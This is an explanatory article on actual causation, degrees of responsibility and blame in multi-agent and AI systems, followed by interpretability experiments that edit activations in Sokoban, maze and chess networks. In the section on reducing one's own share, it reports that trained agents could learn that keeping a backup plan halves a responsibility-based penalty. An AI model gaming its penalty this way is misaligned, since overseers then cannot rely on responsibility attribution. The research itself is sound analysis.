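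Finding an actual cause of a failure can help prevent a repeat. *Robot Pouring* (2025) identifies what made a robot spill a liquid and uses the answer to choose better settings for the robot's next attempt. Finding the cause also matters for accountability, because the agent that took the last step is often not the one whose decision mattered. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, whose tool calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but not who started the task. Even a complete log would record only who asked whom to do what, and the paper describes tracing who actually caused an outcome as a largely unsolved problem.

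### When removing one decision changes nothing

The usual legal test is the but-for test: an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for that event. Suppose two corridor robots each spill water, and either spill would have been enough to wet the floor. With X₁ and X₂ equal to 1 for a spill and F equal to 1 for a wet floor,

F := max(X₁, X₂)

Removing only one spill would still leave the floor wet, so neither robot passes the test for being a cause. Each fails only because the other also spilled. If both spills had been needed to wet the floor, both robots would have passed.

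Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the but-for test but allow the investigator to hold other variables fixed while applying it. An event, or a combination of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** The event and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** With some other variables held fixed, changing the event would have prevented the outcome.
- **AC3:** The event contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the other conditions. This stops "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" from being the cause of a fire.

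Halpern and Pearl published two versions of this definition, and Halpern later published a third. They differ only in AC2.

| Version | Values that the fixed variables may take | Verdict on the two spills |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any | Each spill is a cause |
| Updated (2005) | Any, with a stricter safeguard | Each spill is a cause |
| Modified (2015) | Only their actual values | The two spills together are the cause, and each is part of it |

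Under the original version, we can suppose the second robot did not spill. The floor is then wet if the first robot spills and dry if it doesn't, so the first spill is a cause. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl argue that some causes can be found only by giving other variables values they did not actually have. The modified version does not allow this. Since the second robot did spill, the floor would be dry only if both actions changed.

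A convenient choice of hypothetical values can make almost anything look like a cause. The older versions therefore add a condition, AC2(b), which requires that the outcome still happen when the suspected cause keeps its actual value and the other variables take their hypothetical values, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.

This safeguard was too weak at first. In one of Halpern's examples, A loads B's gun but B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner with another gun. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C hadn't. The updated version also tests what happens if only some of these changes occur. If neither B nor C shoots, the prisoner survives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading is not a cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) objects that Halpern and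 Pearl never explained in what sense AC2(b) makes a cause sufficient for its effect. The modified version doesn't need a separate safeguard, because the condition holds automatically when the fixed variables keep their actual values.

The three versions agree more often than these examples suggest. Halpern proves that any individual event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three, and that anything that is part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the other two. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) restates the second result for fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show how component failures combine.

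The choice of variables can matter more than the choice of version. Suppose we add a variable B that is 1 only if the second robot spills and the first does not, and write F := max(X₁, B). The floor is wet in the same cases as before. But B was actually 0, and if we hold it at 0, the floor is dry without the first spill. The first robot's spill is now the only cause under every version, and the second robot's spill isn't even part of a cause. Halpern, who makes this point with lightning and a dropped match, regards it as a strength, because a modeler can add the variable to express an interest in whether the outcome came about through one particular route. But the modeler can also clear one of two robots that did the same thing by choosing which variables to include.

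### The rock that arrived first

Extra variables are sometimes necessary. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, a situation philosophers call pre-emption. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without it, even though her rock broke the bottle. A model with variables only for the two throws represents them in the same way as the two spills.

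Halpern and Pearl add variables for whether each rock hits the intact bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, and Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit. Under the modified definition, we hold Billy's actual miss fixed and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw never saves the bottle, whichever variables we hold at their actual values, so his throw is not a cause.

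*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) suggests thinking of Suzy as a car's autopilot, Billy as the human driver overseeing it, and the bottle as an injured pedestrian. An investigator would then need to know what each of them did to the car, as well as what each decided. *AUDITA* (2026) applies the modified definition to messages between autonomous agents. It similarly lets a message count as a cause only if its effect reached the state that produced the outcome.

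### A number for responsibility

Actual causation is all or nothing, but people distinguish between a voter who decided an election and one of many who voted for a landslide winner. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. In a 6–5 vote, each vote for the winner was already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so the degree is 1/6.

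Only the second robot's spill has to change for the first robot's spill to matter, so k = 1 and the first robot's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same calculation gives the second robot 1/2. Degrees don't always add up to 1 as they do in this case. If both spills had been necessary, each robot would have had degree 1.

The formula seems better suited to ranking causes than to measuring them. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that it matches how people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) acknowledges that counting changes is naive and suggests 1/2ᵏ, which sometimes fits intuition better. That formula would leave the two robots at 1/2 each but lower each voter in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32. The result also depends on the model. Suzy's degree is 1/2 if the model includes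 only the throws, and 1 if it also includes the hits, because Billy's miss then needs no change. But the value of 1 depends on a case in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses. If we rule out that case as unreasonable, Suzy's degree is 1/2 again.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes a different objection, that the formula ignores how many combinations an agent belongs to. Suppose three robots all spill water, and the floor gets wet if robot 3 spills or if robots 1 and 2 both do. The floor would have stayed dry if robot 3 and either robot 1 or robot 2 had not spilled. Robot 3 belongs to both of these combinations and the other robots to one each, but the formula gives all three a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

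The paper's alternative is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among players. Each player's share is the amount they add to the total when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. Here robot 3 gets a share of 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each. Because the shares add up to 1, they are easier to interpret as a division of responsibility within one case than the Chockler–Halpern degree, which is meant for comparisons between cases.

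### Decisions that react to other decisions

Causes are also harder to identify when agents act in sequence, because changing one decision can change later ones. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. All three definitions count the antidote as a cause of survival because the poison would have killed the victim without it, even though the assassin would not have added the poison if the antidote had not been there.

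To fix this, Halpern excludes imagined situations that are less normal than what happened, such as the assassin poisoning coffee that contains no antidote. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that this isn't always enough and propose modeling what each agent knew when it acted.

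A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) extends the MDP to several agents that each see only part of the environment. Every agent has an information state, which contains whatever it remembers and uses to choose an action. The researchers turn the process into a structural causal model by giving each variable an equation with its own noise term U:

- state: Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, U)
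- observation: Oₜ = g(Sₜ, U)
- agent i's information state: Iᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Oᵢ,ₜ, U)
- agent i's action: Aᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ, U)

Here g stands for a different function in each line, and Aₜ₋₁ contains all the agents' previous actions. Counterfactuals work as they do for a single agent, except that when we replace one agent's action, the others respond according to their policies. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the noise and all the policies are known.

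Two examples show what goes wrong with the but-for test. In the first, an assassin can poison a victim's water at either of two moments, and always does so unless the water already contains poison. The assassin poisons it at the first moment and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Removing only the first poisoning doesn't save the victim, because the assassin would then poison the water at the second moment. Under the but-for test, the cause is therefore the combination of poisoning the water at the first moment and *not* poisoning it at the second, which is odd because the second action is harmless.

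In the other example, a bodyguard has one dose of antidote and puts it in the water rather than the wine. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death, because antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the poison had still gone there. But this assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim. Taking normality into account doesn't fix the definition. It rules out the imagined case in which poison and antidote end up in the same drink, but then nothing counts as a cause of death, not even the poisoning.

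Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition works in three steps:

1. Find a minimal set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome.
2. Rerun the episode with those changes and check what each agent knew when it took each of these actions.
3. If the agent's information state is the same as in the real episode, the action is part of the cause. If it is different, the action is only a background condition, or contingency.

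In the first example, the minimal set contains the assassin's actions at both moments. The assassin's information is the same in the actual and counterfactual events at the first moment, but differs at the second because the water is clean in the counterfactual. So the first poisoning is the cause, and the later inaction is a contingency. In the second example, changing the assassin's action is enough to prevent the death, so the set doesn't include the bodyguard's action.

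This seems right if we want to know who could have prevented the death. But an explanation of why the poison was in the wine rather than the water should still mention the bodyguard, whose choice determined that. The two answers are compatible because they concern different outcomes.

### How an agent could reduce its own share

When several actions have to change, Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt the Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility by dividing the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and contingency. An agent's degree of responsibility is its highest value across all causes.

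Under this definition, a wrongdoer can be less responsible for a harm because they would have tried again. An assassin who would poison the water only once has a degree of responsibility of 1. An assassin with a backup plan has a degree of 1/2, because preventing the death means changing two actions, one of which is a contingency, even though both assassins did exactly the same thing in the episode.

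Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of the count:

degree = Σ b_c (m_c / k_c) / Σ b_c

The sum runs over every combination c of a cause, an alternative action and a contingency. Here b_c is the combination's weight, m_c is the number of the agent's actions in the cause, and k_c is the number of actions in the cause and contingency, minus the agent's own contingency actions. Both assassins now have degree 1. Because the formula averages over many causes, it can also account for how many of them an agent takes part in, which addresses the game-theoretic objection.

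Such loopholes matter most if agents can anticipate how investigators will assign responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that weigh a benefit, such as a shorter journey, against a penalty for being responsible for a collision. An agent trained with a penalty based on the original degree of responsibility could learn that having a backup plan halves the penalty.

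### Tests on a card game

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on a team version of Goofspiel. In each round, the players see a prize card and each play one card from their hand. The team with the higher total wins the prize. Two agents following simple hand-written rules played against two partly random opponents. For each of five deck sizes, the researchers took 50 games that the agents did not win and searched exhaustively for causes involving up to four actions.

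In one simple five-round game, every player matched every prize and the game ended 0–0. The search found 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and contingency. The first agent could have won the game for the team by changing only its opening card, so its Chockler–Halpern degree is 1. Changing the second agent's opening card would have made a difference only with one more change, so its degree is 1/2. But that further change could be to the second agent's own later play, which the corrected formula doesn't count. As the researchers considered more of the 19 combinations, most of the responsibility shifted from the first agent to the second.

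In most six-round games, where the agents take 12 actions in total, the Halpern–Pearl definition counted at least two actions as causes when the agent would have had different information in the imagined case, and the but-for test counted at least three. Most games had at least 13 Halpern–Pearl causes, of which at least four relied on unnecessary changes. In the worst-affected games, correcting these problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. Correcting only for unnecessary changes altered the Chockler–Halpern degrees in just one of 250 games.

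The tests show that the choice of definition often matters. They don't show which definition is best, because the researchers measured violations of properties they had proposed themselves and did not ask people who had lost the game for their views.

### Searching for causes more efficiently

An exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical. Halpern proves that checking whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, and no known method for solving NP-complete problems stays fast as the problems grow. Triantafyllou and Radanovic therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that tries many paths and spends more time on the promising ones.

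Each path through the search tree builds up a set of changes by choosing a time step, an agent and an alternative action, then either stopping or adding another change. The algorithm reruns the game with these changes. If the outcome improves, it calculates the degree of responsibility each agent would get from this set. A second score measures how close the team came to winning, which helps before the algorithm has found a cause. Both scores guide later paths. Once a set of changes improves the outcome, the algorithm skips any larger set that contains it, because the larger set would not be minimal. If it later finds a smaller set within it that also improves the outcome, it removes the larger set's influence on the search.

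In ten-round games of Euchre, tree search found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion. For Spades, the figures were 350,000 and 6.2 billion. These comparisons overstate the method's advantage, because an exhaustive search may also find the right answer long before it finishes. To find the right answer, tree search needed almost five times fewer steps than a well-organised exhaustive search in one setting and at least 30% fewer in four others. Neither method can confirm that a cause is minimal until it has checked the smaller sets.

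The researchers also tested the method without knowing the noise. They drew ten possible noise settings that fitted each recorded game and averaged the results. Every agent's degree was within 0.25 of the correct value in more than three-quarters of runs. More computing time would not have removed the remaining error, because the recorded games did not contain enough information about the noise.

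*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) instead turns the search for causes into a logic problem for an automatic solver, starting with a simplified model and refining it as necessary. The method found causes of safety violations in the MountainCar and LunarLander tasks and in a simulated F-16 autopilot. The paper leaves for future work systems in which an agent still has choices to make. *AUDITA* still searches exhaustively, but only through the part of the record that concerns the incident.

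### Effects that pass through other agents

An action that clearly affected an outcome may have done so by changing what someone else did. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI system that recommends sepsis treatments to a clinician, who can override them. Suppose a patient dies after treatment C, and a counterfactual analysis finds that the patient would probably have lived if the AI had recommended E. This could be because E is a better treatment, or because E would have alarmed the clinician, who would then have chosen something else.

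To measure the effect that passes through the clinician, the method compares three versions of the episode:

1. The AI recommends E, and everyone reacts naturally.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did.
3. The AI recommends C and repeats all its later recorded actions, but the clinician does whatever they did in version 1.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2. The older path-specific effect, which follows influence along chosen arrows in the causal graph, uses only two versions and gives strange results here. It is always zero for a clinician who looks only at the patient and ignores the AI, even though a different treatment would change the patient's condition and therefore the clinician's later decisions. Adding the missing arrow causes the opposite problem, since the effect can then be positive for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

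The researchers simulated failed treatments and identified 9,197 alternative actions by the AI or the clinician that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. At a fairly high level of trust in the AI, close to 40% of the AI's alternatives had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, attributing the failure only to the AI's choice of treatment would leave out most of the explanation.

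In a follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide the total effect of an action between the agents and the environment. In their example, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. They first calculate how much the outcome would have changed if all agents had reacted to the override but the override itself had not affected the patient. This is 0.374, or 45.6% of the total. They attribute the remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, to changes in the patient's state.

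The Shapley value then splits the agents' part between the AI and the clinician, because their separate effects often don't add up to their joint effect. In the simulations, the discrepancy was as large as 95%. Each time step gets a share of the patient's part based on how much knowing what would have happened at that step reduces uncertainty about the effect. Nearly all of the patient's part goes to step 13, three steps after the override.

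The split of an effect between agents and environment depends on which part is calculated first. Suppose a different drug would have saved the patient, but only with a follow-up dose that the clinician would then have ordered. The method first calculates the effect of the follow-up alone, which is zero, so it attributes 0% of the total effect to the agents and 100% to the patient's state. If it first calculated the effect of the drug alone, that would also be zero, and the agents would get 100%. The shares add up to the total effect in either order, because the second is whatever remains after subtracting the first.

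A second experiment shows that the method is also poorly suited to judging an agent that only gives instructions. In the experiment, a language model, the planner, instructs two trained agents that deliver objects in a grid world. The researchers forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The planner still scored 0. An agent that only gives instructions will always score 0, because it can't affect the environment directly and the method fixes every agent's later actions when it calculates these scores.

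### Replaying language-model agents

Since 2026, researchers have applied similar methods to language-model agents, which act in steps such as searching, calling tools and writing to memory. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats a recorded run as a structural causal model. It changes one step, reruns the agent from there, and repeats this many times to estimate the distribution of outcomes. In its basic test, the agent makes the same decision again with nothing else changed. If the outcome varies widely, it depended heavily on that step. When several steps interact, the method uses Shapley values to divide credit among them.

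*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that a step with almost no direct effect can still have a large total effect by changing a later choice, as when an AI's recommendation changes a clinician's decision. It also advises against testing a step by deleting it, because that puts the agent in a situation unlike any it normally meets.

These replays are practical because investigators can rerun the same model from the same text. But the model makes new random choices after the changed step, so the replays estimate the effect of an intervention rather than the counterfactual outcome of the recorded run.

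### Responsibility without blame

These numbers don't show that anyone did something wrong. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the agent's expected degree of responsibility over all the situations it considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

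When the corridor robot slips because its warning lamp has blown, its choice of the short route has a degree of responsibility of 1, since the long route would have been safe. To calculate blame, suppose that half of all days are wet and the lamp fails on 2% of them. When the lamp is dark, the floor is wet about 2% of the time, and the robot then slips with probability 0.8. The degree of blame for taking the short route is therefore about 0.016. It would be 0 for someone who believed that lamps never fail.

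The robot's policy contains no beliefs about lamps, so it makes more sense to apply this calculation to the people who deployed it. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may care about what someone should have known. A doctor who didn't know that a drug was dangerous for patients with high blood pressure has no blame relative to their actual beliefs, but may have a lot relative to what a competent doctor would have found out. Likewise, the developers could have predicted that a risk of 0.016 per trip would lead to about 16 slips over 1,000 trips with a dark lamp.

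Blame can also fall on an agent that didn't cause the outcome. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause, because the fish would have died whatever B did. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause too. B gets some blame if it didn't know how much A was dumping, since its 60 kilograms might have been decisive.

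Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest combining blame with their division of effects. In the sepsis example, a clinician could be expected to foresee how a treatment would affect the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI would respond. The clinician would then get 73.5% of the blame for failing to override the AI, because the other 26.5% of the effect depended on the AI's later reactions. These percentages are misleadingly precise because they depend on the order of calculation.

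Another approach ties responsibility to whether a person could have prevented the outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a driver who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision by braking. The lorry driver might be responsible, however, if the analysis also included the earlier decision to follow so closely.

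Chockler and Halpern do not present even their degree of blame as a moral verdict, since it ignores intentions, the available alternatives and the consequences of those alternatives. In their example, President Truman was clearly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether his decision was morally wrong also requires considering what else he could have done.

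## Changing the agent's internal activations to test what drives its actions

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of computations inside neural networks, use experiments to try to find out how an agent's network arrives at a decision. They change an activation that they think matters, let the rest of the network run as usual, and check whether the action changes as they predicted. Tracing an outcome back to a decision doesn't explain how the network made that decision. A record of the corridor robot's slip, for example, doesn't show which part of the network made the robot take the short route when the lamp was dark.

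One reason to change an agent's activations is that a network can contain information it never uses, so finding information there does not show that the agent acts on it. Another is that networks are unusually easy to experiment on. Each activation is computed from earlier ones by a known equation, so the network is already a structural causal model, and researchers don't have to guess its graph or infer hidden noise. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) treats replacing an activation as an intervention in Pearl's sense. But a network may have thousands or millions of activations, and few of them have an obvious meaning.

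### Reading, adding and replacing activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from the network's activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights learned from examples. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction.

Suppose the corridor robot's network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂. Both are 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark, but the robot takes the long route only if h₁ is above 0.5. A probe can predict the route perfectly from h₂, but setting h₂ to 0 does not change the route. If h₁ is set to 0 while the lamp is lit, the robot takes the short route. On the training data, a probe could also predict whether the floor is wet from either unit with 100% accuracy, although the floor is not one of the network's inputs.

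Researchers mostly use three kinds of edit:

- **Adding a concept vector**, often called steering, changes g to g + αw_k, where α sets the strength. This raises the probe's score for answer k.
- **Activation patching** replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input.
- **Ablation** removes an activation's contribution, for example by setting it to zero.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) connects these edits to two causal claims. A component is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if patching it into a run that lacks the relevant information makes the behaviour appear. In the robot's network, h₁ passes both tests and h₂ passes neither.

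### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The most thorough work of this kind on reinforcement learning agents concerns Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network for such games. It has no explicit model of what its actions will do, but it solves more levels when researchers make it wait a few steps before moving. This could mean it plans, or that it has learned complicated rules of thumb that benefit from extra computation.

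In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a DRC agent. Each of the agent's three layers stores 32 activations for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The researchers trained probes on these activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never.

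Each probe had just 160 parameters and took only the 32 activations for the square it was predicting as input. It still predicted these future events far better than a similar probe that read the board itself, so the agent's network must do most of the computation behind the predictions. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate. In several examples, they added a wall across the predicted route, and the probes soon predicted a different one.

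To test whether these apparent plans affect behaviour, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. The unedited agent takes the short route. In some levels the choice concerned the agent's own path, and in others the path of a box. The edit had two parts:

1. At every step, add the "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route.
2. Add the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box has moved that way.

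An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, Bush and colleagues repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar length. The table shows the percentage of successes, averaged over five vectors of each kind.

| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
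|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors steered the agent surprisingly well. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some must have steered the agent often and others hardly at all. Because there are only two routes, a disturbance that stops the agent from taking the short one may be enough to make it take the long one. The 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they vary less than 200 separate designs would. Even so, the probe vectors worked much better than the random ones in every layer.

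In another experiment, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter later. The agent solved none of them when it had no time to wait before moving. Adding vectors to its activations for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, made it solve levels that it otherwise failed. This result is harder to attribute to disturbance, because random damage to a network rarely makes it better at a puzzle.

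### Probes that predict but barely steer

In a concurrent study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and tested it on difficult levels from a standard collection instead of specially designed ones. They compared probes for the same two directions with probes for which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next. The table shows, in percentages, how well each probe predicted (its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases) and how often editing its reading changed the action accordingly.

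| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Effect, average | Effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The next-box probe predicts which box the agent will move reasonably well, but editing the activations it reads almost never changes the agent's choice. These activations therefore seem not to control that choice, although someone relying only on the probe's predictions would have concluded that they do.

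The best-case column counts an edit as successful if at least one of the three alternative directions worked without leaving the box obviously stuck. Taufeeque and colleagues added this measure because the agent tended to resist edits that would have pushed a box where it would get stuck. The measure is generous, but the resistance suggests that the edited direction is one of several things that determine the push. When they stopped editing, the agent usually abandoned the inferior plan and worked out a better one. They suspect that some edits failed because they changed only the current square, leaving contradictory information about other squares.

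The agent-direction vectors worked more than 90% of the time for Bush and colleagues but 7% of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues, which may be explained by differences in how they were tested. Bush and colleagues edited every square on the short route at every step, in levels that offered one clear alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square in crowded levels, where the pushes largely determine where the agent has to walk. In their own simple test levels, the vectors did control which of two equally good paths the agent took.

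The same study explains why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Circling gives the network more computation before an irreversible push, although a model of the environment alone would imply that it is a mistake, since every step carries a penalty of 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's plan, as read by the box-direction probe, improved faster during these circles than at other times. When they made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

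### The circuit behind the plan

Probes mix many activations together. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead inspected all 96 channels in the DRC agent's hidden state, each of which holds one value for every square. They identified 59 "path channels" that represent planned movements. For example, a high value in a box-right channel at some square means the agent will push a box right from there.

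They tested this classification by erasing what chosen channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, they also erased a random 37 of them, which still reduced the rate by 41.3%.

Editing the channels directly also changed the agent's next action more often than editing along the probes' vectors. Edits to box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for the box-direction probe, and edits to agent-movement channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, against 20.7% for the agent-direction probe. Edits to four channels that carry the chosen action to the output succeeded most often, at 99.7%, but this is the least surprising result because an edit that close to the output bypasses most of the decision.

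Because the channels have clear meanings, the researchers could read part of the planning procedure from the weights that connect them:

1. The network places short path segments next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend these segments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
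4. Where two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

They tested several of these steps by intervening on the network. Removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left two competing plans active at once. When they made the negative values at walls positive, the network planned a path straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, this change kept the network from erasing a path in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves, but only 48.9% for channels that store imminent ones.

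The agent usually takes the shorter route because a short plan connects a box to a target sooner. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the researchers found no sign that the path channels represent a route's total penalty. In one level, they initialized the network with two partial plans, for routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares from completion. The agent took the longer route. When the longer plan had three squares left to fill, the agent took the shorter one.

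Four more separately trained networks developed similar channels and connections. The account is incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear interpretation and the researchers can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another. It also revises their earlier tentative conclusion that the agent does not compare alternative plans.

Finding such structures takes good guesses about what to look for. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network, but not the published answer, and asked whether the network forms plans. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of Bush and colleagues' 11 findings. They did better at probing than at intervening, and missed that the network plans from both ends. Several simpler AI research systems recovered less than a fifth of the findings, partly because early on they chose unsuitable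 concepts to probe for.

### A maze network with two goals

Editing activations can also help distinguish between explanations that fit the training data equally well. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. The corridor robot's training data left a similar ambiguity between the lamp and the floor.

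In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer seemed to track the cheese's position. They replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes. The agent's most likely action at a fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry information about the cheese's position, but also something else about the maze.

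The researchers could often redirect the agent to a chosen position by raising a single activation there, out of 32,768 in total. This did not work for every position, and the edit, like the real cheese, had less influence when it was far from the agent's usual path to the corner.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a much stronger player, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future moves. The researchers switched off the search and tested whether the network alone considers future moves. The network processes each of the 64 squares separately in 15 layers, so they could patch the activations for one square in one layer at a time.

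They made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, and copied activations from the altered position into a run on the original. Because many such changes would disrupt simple pattern recognition as well as look-ahead, they kept only those that strongly affected Leela's choice but had little effect on a smaller, weaker network.

The third move is the player's next one after the opponent's reply. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares with no obvious role in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A single connection often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, and removing it had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 connections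 in the same component.

These results came from puzzles that Leela solves and the weaker network doesn't, so they show that Leela sometimes looks ahead, but not how often. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, but the importance of future squares depended heavily on the type of puzzle.

A later paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), shows that a computation can affect the network's output without determining the move. The researchers read off the move that Leela would choose after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, Leela would have chosen the winning move after a middle layer, but the final layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. Look-ahead was still active in these puzzles, and patching the third move's square still lowered the probability of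 the winning move. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles. An experiment that tested only for look-ahead would therefore give the wrong explanation of why Leela played the quiet move.

### Edits that no real input would produce

An edit may put the network into a state that never occurs in play, and the resulting action may then only show how the network breaks. For example, when Bush and colleagues made their vectors too strong, the success rate fell, and editing more squares made it fall further. Taufeeque and colleagues found that strong edits could make their agent act at random.

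Random vectors of equal length are a partial control, because they show what a disturbance of that size does on its own. Taufeeque and colleagues also kept their edits as small as possible. To raise a probe's score to a chosen level α, they changed the activations h to

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

where p is the probe's vector. This is the smallest change that reaches α, and it leaves h alone if the score is already high enough. In the later study, they erased only what a channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute the rest from the current board, which kept the activations closer to those seen in training.

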